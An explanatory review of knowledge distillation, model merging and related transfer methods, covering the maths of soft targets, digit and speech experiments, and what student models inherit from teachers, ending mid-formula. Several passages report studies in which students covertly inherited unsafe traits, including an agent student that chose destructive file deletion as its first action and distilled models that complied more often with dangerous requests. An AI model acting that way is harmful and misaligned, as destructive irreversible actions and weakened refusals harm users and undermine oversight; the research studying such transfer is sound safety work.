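# Learning from trained models: distillation, merging and other knowledge transfer, and what students inherit

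## What a trained model can pass on, and through which channels

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, usually from data such as text that people wrote or photographs that people labelled. A developer can also start from a network that is already trained. The new model may imitate the older one's answers or reuse its weights. Either way, it acquires things the older model learned from data that the new developer may never see. Researchers call the older model the teacher and the new one the student. Training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

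*A Unifying Perspective on Model Reuse* (2025), a survey of ways to select and adapt existing models, traces the practice to the 1990s, when researchers used trained networks to extract features for recognising waveforms and handwritten characters. Large models have made it far more attractive. *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning*, a review by Zheng, Shen and colleagues (Nature Machine Intelligence, January 2025), calls it "learn from model" and contrasts it with learning from data. One reason the review gives for learning from models is that the training data are unavailable, because text may contain private communications and its owners rarely publish what gives them a commercial edge. Another is that few organisations can pay to train a large model from scratch. Many strong models are also available only through an API, an interface through which a customer sends text and receives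 text back, so outsiders can get only the outputs.

Working from a trained model spares a researcher direct contact with sensitive records, but it protects privacy less than it seems to, because what the model passes on may still contain traces of those records. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, cite work by Behrens and Zdeborová in which distillation transmitted information about memorised examples that the student had never seen.

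In the 2023 version of their survey, Zheng and colleagues sort the methods into five families:

- Model tuning adapts an existing model to a new task. It may change the weights, add small trainable parts, improve the prompt or attach an outside database.
- Model distillation trains a student, usually a smaller one, to match a teacher. The survey concentrates on cases without the original data, where researchers use the teacher itself to synthesise training inputs.
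- Model reuse combines several models, by pooling their predictions or by fusing their weights into one network.
- Meta-learning draws on many tasks, or many trained models, to find a starting point from which a new task needs only a few examples.
- Model editing changes particular pieces of knowledge, such as an outdated fact, and tries to leave all other answers as they were.

### How the training signal works

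A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (Dividing the logits by a "temperature" above 1 beforehand would bring the three closer together.)

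Training also needs a measure of error, and the usual one is cross-entropy. For ordinary text it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A teacher can supply a richer target, its whole set of probabilities $q$, known as soft targets. The error then has two parts, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out:

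$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures the teacher's own uncertainty and does not depend on the student. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, which reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. If the teacher has the three probabilities above and the student assigns equal probability to all three outcomes, the cross-entropy is 1.10, of which 0.83 is the teacher's entropy and 0.27 is the KL divergence. (This is the "forward" divergence. Swapping $q$ and $p$ gives the "reverse" divergence, which leads to different compromises when the student cannot match the teacher exactly.) A gradient step uses the slope of the error with respect to each weight to move every weight slightly downhill, and training repeats such steps many times.

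Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example prompts and answers, and the answers often come from another model. For example, the public SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model, contain answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. This stage can strongly affect how the final model behaves. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that Gemini base models given only SFT closely resembled the production models on a range of safety tests.

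Fine-tuning every weight is expensive, so many experiments use LoRA, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means learning about 66,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The rank can also affect what a student inherits. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers. The transfer grew and then shrank as they raised the rank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

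### Four channels

The five families group methods by purpose, but grouping them by what passes from one model to another is more useful for understanding what a new model inherits. Model reuse, for example, includes both pooling predictions, which requires only the models' outputs, and fusing weights, which requires the models themselves.

Probabilities carry the most information per token, because they show the student how the teacher ranked every possible token. Training on them requires the two models to share a vocabulary, because their probabilities do not line up if they split the same sentence into different pieces. It also requires access to the teacher's probabilities or the scores behind them (logits), which commercial providers often withhold. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises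 Safety*, considered this kind of training but had to drop it because the logits of their teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, were not available.

They instead sent o1-mini about 28,000 prompts and fine-tuned open models on its written replies. Anyone who can query a model, or find its answers online, can do the same. The student learns which token the teacher chose at each position, but not how likely the other tokens were.

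Both methods usually train the student on text that somebody else wrote. In use, however, the student continues from its own text, including any mistakes, and perfect solutions don't show it how to recover from them. Small errors can therefore compound. Song and Zheng note that with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the cumulative error over $T$ steps grows with $\epsilon T^2$ in the worst case. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher score the result. The access it requires to the teacher depends on the type of score. Full matching needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position of the student's text. A simpler version needs only the probability that the teacher gives to each token the student chose. Training reinforces the token if this probability is higher than the student's own and suppresses it otherwise, but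 suppressing a bad token doesn't show the student which token would be better. A teacher that returns only text can still grade whole answers, for instance against a list of criteria.

Transferring knowledge through weights requires only the model's files, not its outputs. The simplest way to merge two networks with the same structure is to average their weights, $W_{\text{new}} = \lambda W_1 + (1-\lambda)W_2$. A variant adds "task vectors", the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. Copying weights carries over everything in them, including unwanted traits, and so does ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from a base model's weights. A distilled language model therefore tends to inherit from two models, the teacher it was trained to imitate and the model that supplied its starting weights, and a habit may come from either.

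### How to test for inheritance

An experiment on file deletion shows why a before-and-after comparison is not enough. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response. This teacher then wrote plans for harmless jobs such as listing directories. The researchers removed every plan that contained a destructive word or tool, trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest, and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The student's first substantive action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for Llama without this training.

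To check how much of the difference came from the teacher, the team trained two control students through the same process, using teachers that lacked the trait. One control teacher had learned random harmless tasks. The other had learned the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of every destructive one.

| Model | Destructive first action, single turn | Destructive first action, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction, several turns |
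|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without this training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control student, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-turn test, the controls also became more destructive, although their teachers had not been taught to delete. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the teachers' terse plans, which train students to commit to one action immediately. When the models could look things up before acting, both controls returned to within two points of the untrained model. The student of the deleting teacher stayed 20 points above the reversible-action control, and this gap is a better estimate of what it inherited than the single-turn result.

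Even this control is imperfect, because the students differed in the amount and selection of their data as well as in their teacher. In three training runs, the word filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the deleting teacher's 400 plans, but nearly all of the control teachers' plans. Results on the single-turn test also varied widely across the three runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter removed much less and students still ended well above the untrained models, but the team trained control students only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

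Another design gives two teachers opposite traits and compares their students with each other. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) counts only the difference between the students as transfer and excludes any shift they share. Under one restriction on the training data, the shared shift grew to 116% of its former size while transfer fell to 26%. Comparing the students only with the untrained model would have combined the two effects.

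A control student can show that the teacher matters, but the prompts or the base model may matter too. To separate these effects, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training a base model whose finished version has the trait on a new set of prompts, once with answers from its own model family and once with answers from unrelated models. If the trait appears only with the family's answers, those answers transmit it. If it appears both times, the base model may already have the trait, or the training data may contain so little about the behaviour that the student falls back on what it learned in pretraining. If it appears neither time, the original prompts may have caused it, although the original answers may also have differed in a way that mattered.

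Negative results also need care, because a student can have a trait without showing it. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student trained from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standing instruction as in training. With no opening instruction, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

### Copied, lost and newly produced

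Style is one of the things students copy most readily. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares students that share a base model but had different teachers, and finds that each tends to reproduce its own teacher's grammatical patterns. Ability transfers less reliably. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students of different teachers answered the same prompts in training, and their reasoning became about as long as their own teacher's. But the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark CL-bench and produced the weakest student, at 19.7, while a mid-ranked teacher produced the best student, at 22.8. In one example, the Kimi-K3 student's short reasoning left out a rule about the character it was meant to play.

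A student can also become worse at refusing dangerous requests than it was before distillation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, found this when they distilled larger chat models into smaller ones on harmless instructions, with a loss that gave equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities. Gemma-2-2B originally complied with 16.0% of the dangerous requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. That share rose to 51.4% when training used the model's usual chat formatting, but only to 19.2% when training left out the formatting marks.

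Little of this loss appears to come from the teacher for Gemma on that test, since fine-tuning on the reference answers alone, with no teacher, gave 53.2%. Results for Llama-3.2-3B on another test set, HarmBench, suggest a larger effect from the teacher. Distillation raised harmful compliance from 12.2% to 39.8%, while plain fine-tuning raised it only to 22.5%. The authors attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their Gemma figures on SORRY-Bench suggest that both formats matter together, since the rate stayed below 20% unless teacher and student both used the chat format.

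The remaining possibility is that the transfer produces a behaviour found in neither the teacher nor the original student. Zhang and colleagues tried to make three student models safer by training them on o1-mini's replies to harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. Gemma-2-2B, one of the students, gave them to 5.0% before training and 21.6% after. One possible cause is that roughly a third of o1-mini's replies discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply refusing. Removing those replies reduced the harm, and unsafe answers fell for two of the three students. But the study compared the students only with their untrained versions, so it doesn't show whether another teacher's refusals would have done the same damage. The result could equally count as a loss of Gemma's earlier caution.

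Preferences give a clearer example. Zhao and Zhong told teachers to favour a particular colour, animal or city, trained students on the teachers' unrelated output, and measured how much each of 30 possible answers had gained compared with the untrained student. In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. A teacher told to favour emerald, for instance, could raise "green" more than "emerald" in its student. In one experiment in *The Balloon Effect*, students of a teacher that favoured ravens even became slightly less likely to pick ravens, and roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times as likely to pick snails.

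## A digit classifier taught with soft targets

One of the simplest ways to make a classifier more accurate is to train several networks separately and average their predictions. Running such an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every network has to process every input. In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and colleagues trained a single small model to replace an ensemble by reproducing its predictions. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015) credits them with pioneering model compression. Three researchers at Google introduced the term "distillation" in 2015.

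In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed that people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different size could hold the same knowledge. They suggested thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A small network can learn that mapping from examples without needing human labels, because the teacher supplies the targets.

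### Softening the teacher's answers

The usual label for a photograph of a BMW gives "BMW" a probability of 1 and everything else 0. A trained classifier also gives tiny probabilities to the wrong answers, and "garbage truck" gets a far larger one than "carrot". Similarly, a teacher trained on handwritten digits may give one 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The slides for *Dark knowledge*, a talk by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, show one 2 that resembles a 1 and little else, and another that resembles 0, 3, 7 and 8. The talk's title became the usual name for this information about which classes resemble each other.

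Left as they are, such small probabilities hardly affect training. Cross-entropy weights each class by the teacher's probability for it, so a class at one in a million contributes almost nothing. Caruana's group avoided the problem by making the small model match the teacher's logits directly. Hinton and colleagues instead divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

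Suppose a teacher gives three classes the logits 6, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.018 and 0.002. At a temperature of 4, they are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The order of the classes stays the same, but the two wrong answers now have enough probability to influence the student.

The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, then uses a temperature of 1 after training. If the correct labels are available, it helps to add an ordinary cross-entropy loss with those labels at a temperature of 1. A small student usually can't match the soft targets exactly, and this second loss biases its errors towards the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they gave the second loss considerably less weight than the soft-target loss.

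### The gradient, and why the soft loss is multiplied by T²

The effect of temperature on training follows from the gradient. In the 2015 paper, $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the reverse of Song and Zheng's notation. Let $v_i$ be the teacher's logits and $z_i$ the student's. Since the teacher's probabilities sum to 1, the cross-entropy is

$$C = -\sum_j p_j \log q_j = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_j p_j z_j + \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

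Differentiating with respect to one student logit $z_i$ gives $-p_i/T$ from the first term and $q_i/T$ from the second:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

Training therefore lowers a class's logit when the student gives that class more probability than the teacher does, and raises the logit when the student gives the class less.

If the temperature is much larger than the logits, $e^{x/T}$ is close to $1 + x/T$. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can shift both sets of logits until each averages zero. With $N$ classes, the student's probability is then about $(1 + z_i/T)/N$, the teacher's is about $(1 + v_i/T)/N$, and

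$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

One factor of $1/T$ was already in the gradient, and the other appears because a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, which shrinks the gap between student and teacher. Raising the temperature from 1 to 10 could therefore weaken the soft loss about a hundredfold relative to the loss on the correct labels. Multiplying the soft loss by $T^2$ cancels this effect, so researchers can try different temperatures without changing the balance between the two losses. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) still describes this weighting as the convention.

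Apart from constants, the gradient is that of the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$. Matching logits, as Caruana's group had done, is therefore the high-temperature limit of distillation.

Suppose the teacher's logits are again 6, 2 and 0, and the student's are 6, 0 and 2, so the student has learned the right answer but reversed the order of the two wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the gradient on each swapped logit has a size of only 0.016. At a temperature of 4, with the $T^2$ weighting, it is 0.36, about 23 times as large.

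Paying more attention to unlikely classes doesn't always help. The teacher's training hardly constrains its most negative logits, so they may be mostly noise, and a very small student has no capacity to spare for them. In the digit experiments, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but students with only 30 units did best between 2.5 and 4. The best temperature can be even lower for language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students at a temperature of 1, possibly because many next words are plausible in ordinary text, so a language model's probabilities are often soft already.

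### Digits the student had never seen

Hinton and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They trained it with dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network can't rely too much on any one. They also shifted the training images by up to two pixels in every direction. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, with two layers of 800 units and roughly half as many weights, made 146 errors when it was trained on the labels without dropout or shifted images. It made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20.

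Distillation thus cut the gap between the two networks from 79 errors to 7. The student trained only on unshifted images, so it could benefit from the teacher's training on shifted images only through the soft targets. But the small network that made 146 errors had no protection against overfitting (fitting accidents of the training examples that don't hold for new ones), and the soft targets may have helped partly by reducing it.

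In a second experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. The student made 206 errors on the test set, including 133 on the 1,010 threes, so it classified the other 877 threes correctly. It must have learned to recognize them from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

Most of the remaining errors on threes occurred because the student's bias for "3" was much too low. A bias is a fixed number that a network adds to the logit of a class whatever the image shows, and the student had learned this one without any 3s among its training images. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, total errors fell to 109, with only 14 on threes, so the student now recognised 98.6% of them. The change also caused 22 additional errors on other digits. The researchers chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so the final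 figures are somewhat flattering. Even so, the change could not have taught the student what a 3 looks like, because it adjusted only a single number.

They also trained a student only on sevens and eights. It misclassified 47.3% of the whole test set. After they lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, the error rate fell to 13.2%, although the student had never trained on examples of the other eight digits. The student therefore learned about classes even though all examples of them had been removed from its training data. Later work on subliminal learning found a similar problem with preferences.

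### From digits to speech

The same paper applied distillation to a slightly outdated version of the speech model in Android voice search. The network had about 85 million weights and sorted short slices of audio, called frames, into 14,000 classes of sound. A single network trained on about 2,000 hours of speech classified 58.9% of test frames correctly, and an ensemble of ten such networks reached 61.1%. A single network of the same size, distilled from the ensemble, reached 60.8%, keeping about six-sevenths of the gain. The practical benefit was smaller, with the share of words the system got wrong falling from 10.9% to 10.7% for both the ensemble and the distilled network.

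When a network was trained on only 3% of the examples with ordinary labels, its accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply as it overfitted. With the same 3% and soft targets from a model trained on all the data, accuracy settled at 57.0%, less than two points below the result for the full data set. Hinton and colleagues concluded that soft targets convey regularities that the teacher learned from the other 97%. They also described soft targets as a very good regulariser, meaning something that limits overfitting. Researchers have argued ever since about the relative importance of these two explanations.

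### Similar classes or softer labels?

The sceptical explanation starts from label smoothing, a technique that needs no teacher. It takes a small share $\alpha$ of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. This discourages overconfidence but gives no information about which classes resemble each other.

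Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, pointed out that the two losses have the same form. With $y$ for the correct label and $u$ for equal probabilities over all classes, they are

$$L_{\text{smoothing}} = (1-\alpha)H(y,q) + \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,q)$$

$$L_{\text{distillation}} = (1-\alpha)H(y,q) + \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,q_T)$$

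where the subscript $T$ marks probabilities softened by the temperature. Distillation, on this view, is label smoothing with a learned distribution in place of a flat one. If so, a teacher with poor knowledge of the classes should still be useful. Yuan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with a compact network called MobileNetV2 as the student.

| Source of the targets | Student's accuracy | Gain |
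|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 68.38% | |
| Fully trained teacher | 71.05% | +2.67 |
| Teacher after one pass through the data (15.48% accurate) | 70.65% | +2.27 |
| Hand-made teacher with no class similarities | 70.88% | +2.50 |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 69.32% | +0.94 |

The hand-made teacher is stronger evidence than the barely trained one. With 100 categories, guessing would be right 1% of the time, so a teacher with 15% accuracy has already learned something about the classes. The hand-made teacher always favoured the correct class and divided the rest of the probability equally, so it could not convey any similarities between classes, yet it did nearly as well as the real one. However, ordinary label smoothing achieved only about a third of the gain, so the equivalence was incomplete even here.

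Two later results count against the idea that soft targets help only by being soft. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), which Hinton co-wrote, replaced dropout with label smoothing in training the teacher. The teacher's error rate improved slightly, to 0.59%, but its student's was much worse, at 0.91%. If softness were all that mattered, this teacher should have been at least as useful as the one trained with dropout. A likely explanation is that smoothing pushed all the wrong classes towards the same probability and erased the differences between them. Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, compared the two methods on four text classification tasks. In most settings they moved the student's confidence in opposite directions, and a distilled student took on the confidence of its particular teacher.

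### What happens when data are scarce

Most of these experiments gave the student all the data that the teacher had learned from, so the teacher had little to add. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much of that data the student received. They trained a teacher on all of CIFAR-100, then trained students with the same architecture on part of it, using ordinary labels, the teacher's soft targets, or a version of Yuan and colleagues' hand-made targets.

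| Share of the training data | Accuracy with ordinary labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44% | +0.48 | +9.77 |
| 10% | 35.36% | +0.38 | +25.46 |
| 20% | 53.21% | +0.48 | +16.72 |
| 40% | 65.66% | +0.60 | +8.75 |
| 100% | 74.42% | +0.47 | +2.12 |

Distillation raised accuracy by 25 points when the student had a tenth of the images, but by only two when it had all of them. Label smoothing raised it by about half a point regardless of the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, which has ten broader categories, distillation with a tenth of the data raised accuracy by 6 points, while smoothing slightly reduced it. Lanzillotta and colleagues reject the label-smoothing explanation on this evidence.

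They also tried replacing the teacher's probabilities with its single top answer, and the gains shrank, especially with little data. A teacher usually classifies its own training images correctly, so its top answers differ little from the ordinary labels. Smoothed labels give some probability to the wrong classes, but the same amount to each. Since neither substitute worked nearly as well with little data, most of the large gain probably came from the probabilities that the teacher gave to particular wrong classes. Students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more, though none agreed completely.

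When the student has all the data, a good part of the benefit of distillation can come from regularisation alone, though the amount depends on the task. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher with a target that gave every class the same probability. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 categories, a network trained on labels alone reached 64.0% accuracy. The best setting with a real teacher reached 64.4%, and the best with the uniform target reached 65.7%. The uniform target also did better on a set of spoken commands. But the real teacher did better on the much larger ImageNet, by 70.3% to 68.4%, and with a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

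The two explanations may also overlap. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, counted how many internal features networks used to classify a CIFAR-100 image. Ordinary networks used about 71 on average, the teachers 59 and the distilled students 60. The students relied less on features that occurred in only a few images, as one would expect from regularisation, but they did so by adopting features similar to the teacher's. Kang and Kim also found a correlation of about 0.85 between an ordinary network's mistakes and the similarities in the teacher's probabilities. Some of the dark knowledge is therefore a property of the data set that a student can learn without a teacher if it has enough examples, which would help to explain why a teacher adds so much less when the student trains on the full data set.

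All this evidence is strongest for images. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared internal features and found that distilled image classifiers resembled their teachers more than label-trained ones did, but distilled language models often resembled theirs less. Distillation still helped language models when data were scarce, so it may work by a different mechanism in them.

### Less data, but often more computation

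Lanzillotta and colleagues estimate that a distilled student can match ordinary training with roughly a third of the data. The advantage disappears as the student's data approach or exceed the teacher's. With enough data, label-trained networks overtook distilled ones, which levelled off slightly above their teacher's accuracy. A weak teacher can also limit a student's accuracy. In one test, the researchers retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network on new image sets, then used it as a teacher. With 1,020 pictures of flowers, distilled students reached 41.4% accuracy, compared with 35.8% for students trained on labels. With 75,750 pictures of food, training on labels gave 81.8% and distillation 75.1%, while the teacher's own accuracy was 70.8%.

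Distillation can require more computation than ordinary training even when the student needs fewer examples, because the teacher must also process each example. The team measured this by training language models with 27 million parameters on books, using teachers of 27, 110 and 336 million parameters, and counting the computation for both training the student and running the teacher. In two of the three pairings, distillation needed more computation than ordinary training to reach the same performance.

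The formula that Busbridge and colleagues use to estimate this computation shows why. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so a teacher the same size as the student adds about a third to the computation needed to train the student. A teacher twelve times as large, like the biggest one in the book experiment, adds roughly four times the computation needed to train the student alone. Storing the teacher's outputs and reusing them spreads this extra computation over several students.

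Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied the trade-off with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation uses computation more efficiently than ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who has no teacher and wants only one student will get a better model by using the whole computing budget to train the student directly.

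## Students that disagree with their teachers

A student can be as accurate as its teacher without giving the same answers. Two models that each classify 75% of images correctly may be wrong about different images, so accuracy alone can't show whether a student has copied its teacher's mistakes. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures generalisation separately from fidelity. Generalisation is how well the student predicts the correct labels of new examples, and fidelity is how closely it matches the teacher's predictions, right or wrong. The paper's main measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of test examples on which both models have the same top answer.

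A student's agreement with its teacher should be compared with a baseline, because two accurate models often agree anyway. A model with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of examples, even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore also distilled students from other, unrelated teachers. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

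### Why students fail to match

A student can copy its teacher closely on an easy task. In one experiment, a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits reached about 85% accuracy. It was then distilled into a network with the same architecture, using a very large set of character images. The two networks agreed on more than 99% of test digits, so the student must have repeated nearly all its teacher's mistakes.

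A 56-layer student distilled from a teacher with the same architecture agreed with it on less than 80% of CIFAR-100 test images. Adding synthetic training images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was more accurate than any single student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

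Stanton and colleagues tested several explanations for the low fidelity:

- **Capacity.** An identical student can represent everything its teacher can, so lack of capacity can't be the main cause. With ensemble teachers, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points.
- **Data.** With an ensemble of five as teacher, ordinary flips and crops of the training images gave 84.5% agreement, and the best of many richer schemes gave 86%. Fresh images that the teacher had never seen raised agreement slightly but produced a less accurate student than the teacher's own training images did.
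- **Optimisation.** A 20-layer student agreed with its identical teacher on only 79% of the images it was training on. Nearly 17 times as much training raised this to 83%.

The last result suggests that the disagreement comes from the training process. To test this, the team started students at points on the line between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way along or less ended up matching the teacher poorly, while those that started three-eighths of the way along reached almost 100% agreement. A matching solution existed, but gradient descent did not find it when students started too far away. Starting students from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement on this task.

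Some larger students do match their teachers closely, however. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) describes image generators trained only to match the overall distribution of their teacher's images. Given the same random noise as the teacher, the students still produced almost the same individual images.

### Students that beat an identical teacher

Distilling a network into another of the same design is called self-distillation. The student is often slightly better than its teacher. In one test in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), the student reached 97.40% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 97.16%. A perfect copy would only match its teacher, so the gain depends on imperfect copying.

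Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain the gain as regularisation. A simplified version of their regression problem shows the idea. Suppose the training targets are a sum of patterns of different strengths. Fitting them with a penalty of size $c$ on complexity multiplies a pattern of strength $d$ by $d/(d+c)$. If each new student fits the previous model's predictions, then after $k$ rounds the pattern has shrunk by

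$$\left(\frac{d}{d+c}\right)^k$$

A pattern nine times as strong as the penalty keeps 90% of its size after one round of self-distillation and 59% after five. A pattern only as strong as the penalty keeps 50% after one round and 3% after five. Weak patterns are often noise, so a few rounds can help, but too many also erase useful patterns. Mobahi and colleagues prove that the solution eventually collapses.

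A related explanation is that some labels are wrong. A regularised teacher doesn't fully fit a mislabelled example, so its prediction can be a better target than the label. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) proved for simple models that the student can have a lower test error than its teacher, according to *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek and colleagues, 2024).

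Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that networks with different starting weights learn to detect different useful features, so a student can add its teacher's features to its own. Sarnthein and colleagues found in *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) that students developed relevant features by imitating an untrained network, so a teacher may not need any knowledge to be useful.

These explanations are compatible, and the size of the gain varies. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, ran five generations of self-distillation on CIFAR-10. For one architecture, the last generation had an error rate of 6.1%, compared with 6.4% for a network trained from scratch, but two smaller networks got worse. Averaging the predictions of all five generations of the improved network gave an error rate of 5.2%, while averaging five networks trained separately gave 4.9%. Cho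 and Hariharan suggest successive generations make correlated predictions, which would mean the student had inherited some mistakes even as its accuracy improved.

Students also depart from their teachers in systematic ways. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students exaggerate their teachers' confidence levels. For example, where the teacher is unsure, the student tends to be even less sure. The researchers link this to gradient descent, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Distillation strengthens that tendency, much as repeated rounds do in the regression example, which can improve accuracy while moving the student away from its teacher.

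Fidelity can still matter. Stanton and colleagues mostly gave students at least as much data as their teachers had. In the experiments by Lanzillotta and colleagues, where students had less data than their teachers, closer agreement was associated with larger gains, though agreement remained imperfect.

### When a better teacher produces a worse student

Cho and Hariharan found that a more accurate teacher can be less useful to a small student. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network trained without a teacher had an error rate of 30.24%. With teachers whose error rates were 30.24%, 26.70% and 23.85%, the student's error rates were 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95%. The differences are small, but the student's error rose as the teacher's fell. They found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where the student disagreed most often with the largest teachers.

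This is known as the capacity gap. Cho and Hariharan found that raising the temperature did not help, which ruled out one simple explanation, that a confident teacher's probabilities come to resemble ordinary labels. Distilling through a medium-sized network did not help either. Switching off the distillation loss partway through training lowered the three ImageNet error rates to between 29.0% and 29.4%, better than training without a teacher, but the best teacher still had the worst student. Ending the teacher's training early did help, because it left the teacher with a solution that the student could imitate more easily.

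Busbridge and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show how a better teacher can produce a worse student. The target has 16 components, each of size 1, and the student can represent only four of them. The sum of the squares of a model's components can't exceed 4. A teacher limited to the same four components learns them perfectly and has a squared error of 12, from the 12 components it lacks. A teacher that can represent all 16 must shrink each to one half to stay within the limit, which cuts its error to 4. But its student then copies four half-sized components, so the student's error rises from 12 to 13.

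For language models, Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. It gives the student's loss $L_S$, its cross-entropy on real text:

$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c}\,(1+r^{p})^{-q}\,(A N_S^{-a}+B D_S^{-b})^{g}, \qquad r=\frac{L_T}{d\,\tilde L_S}$$

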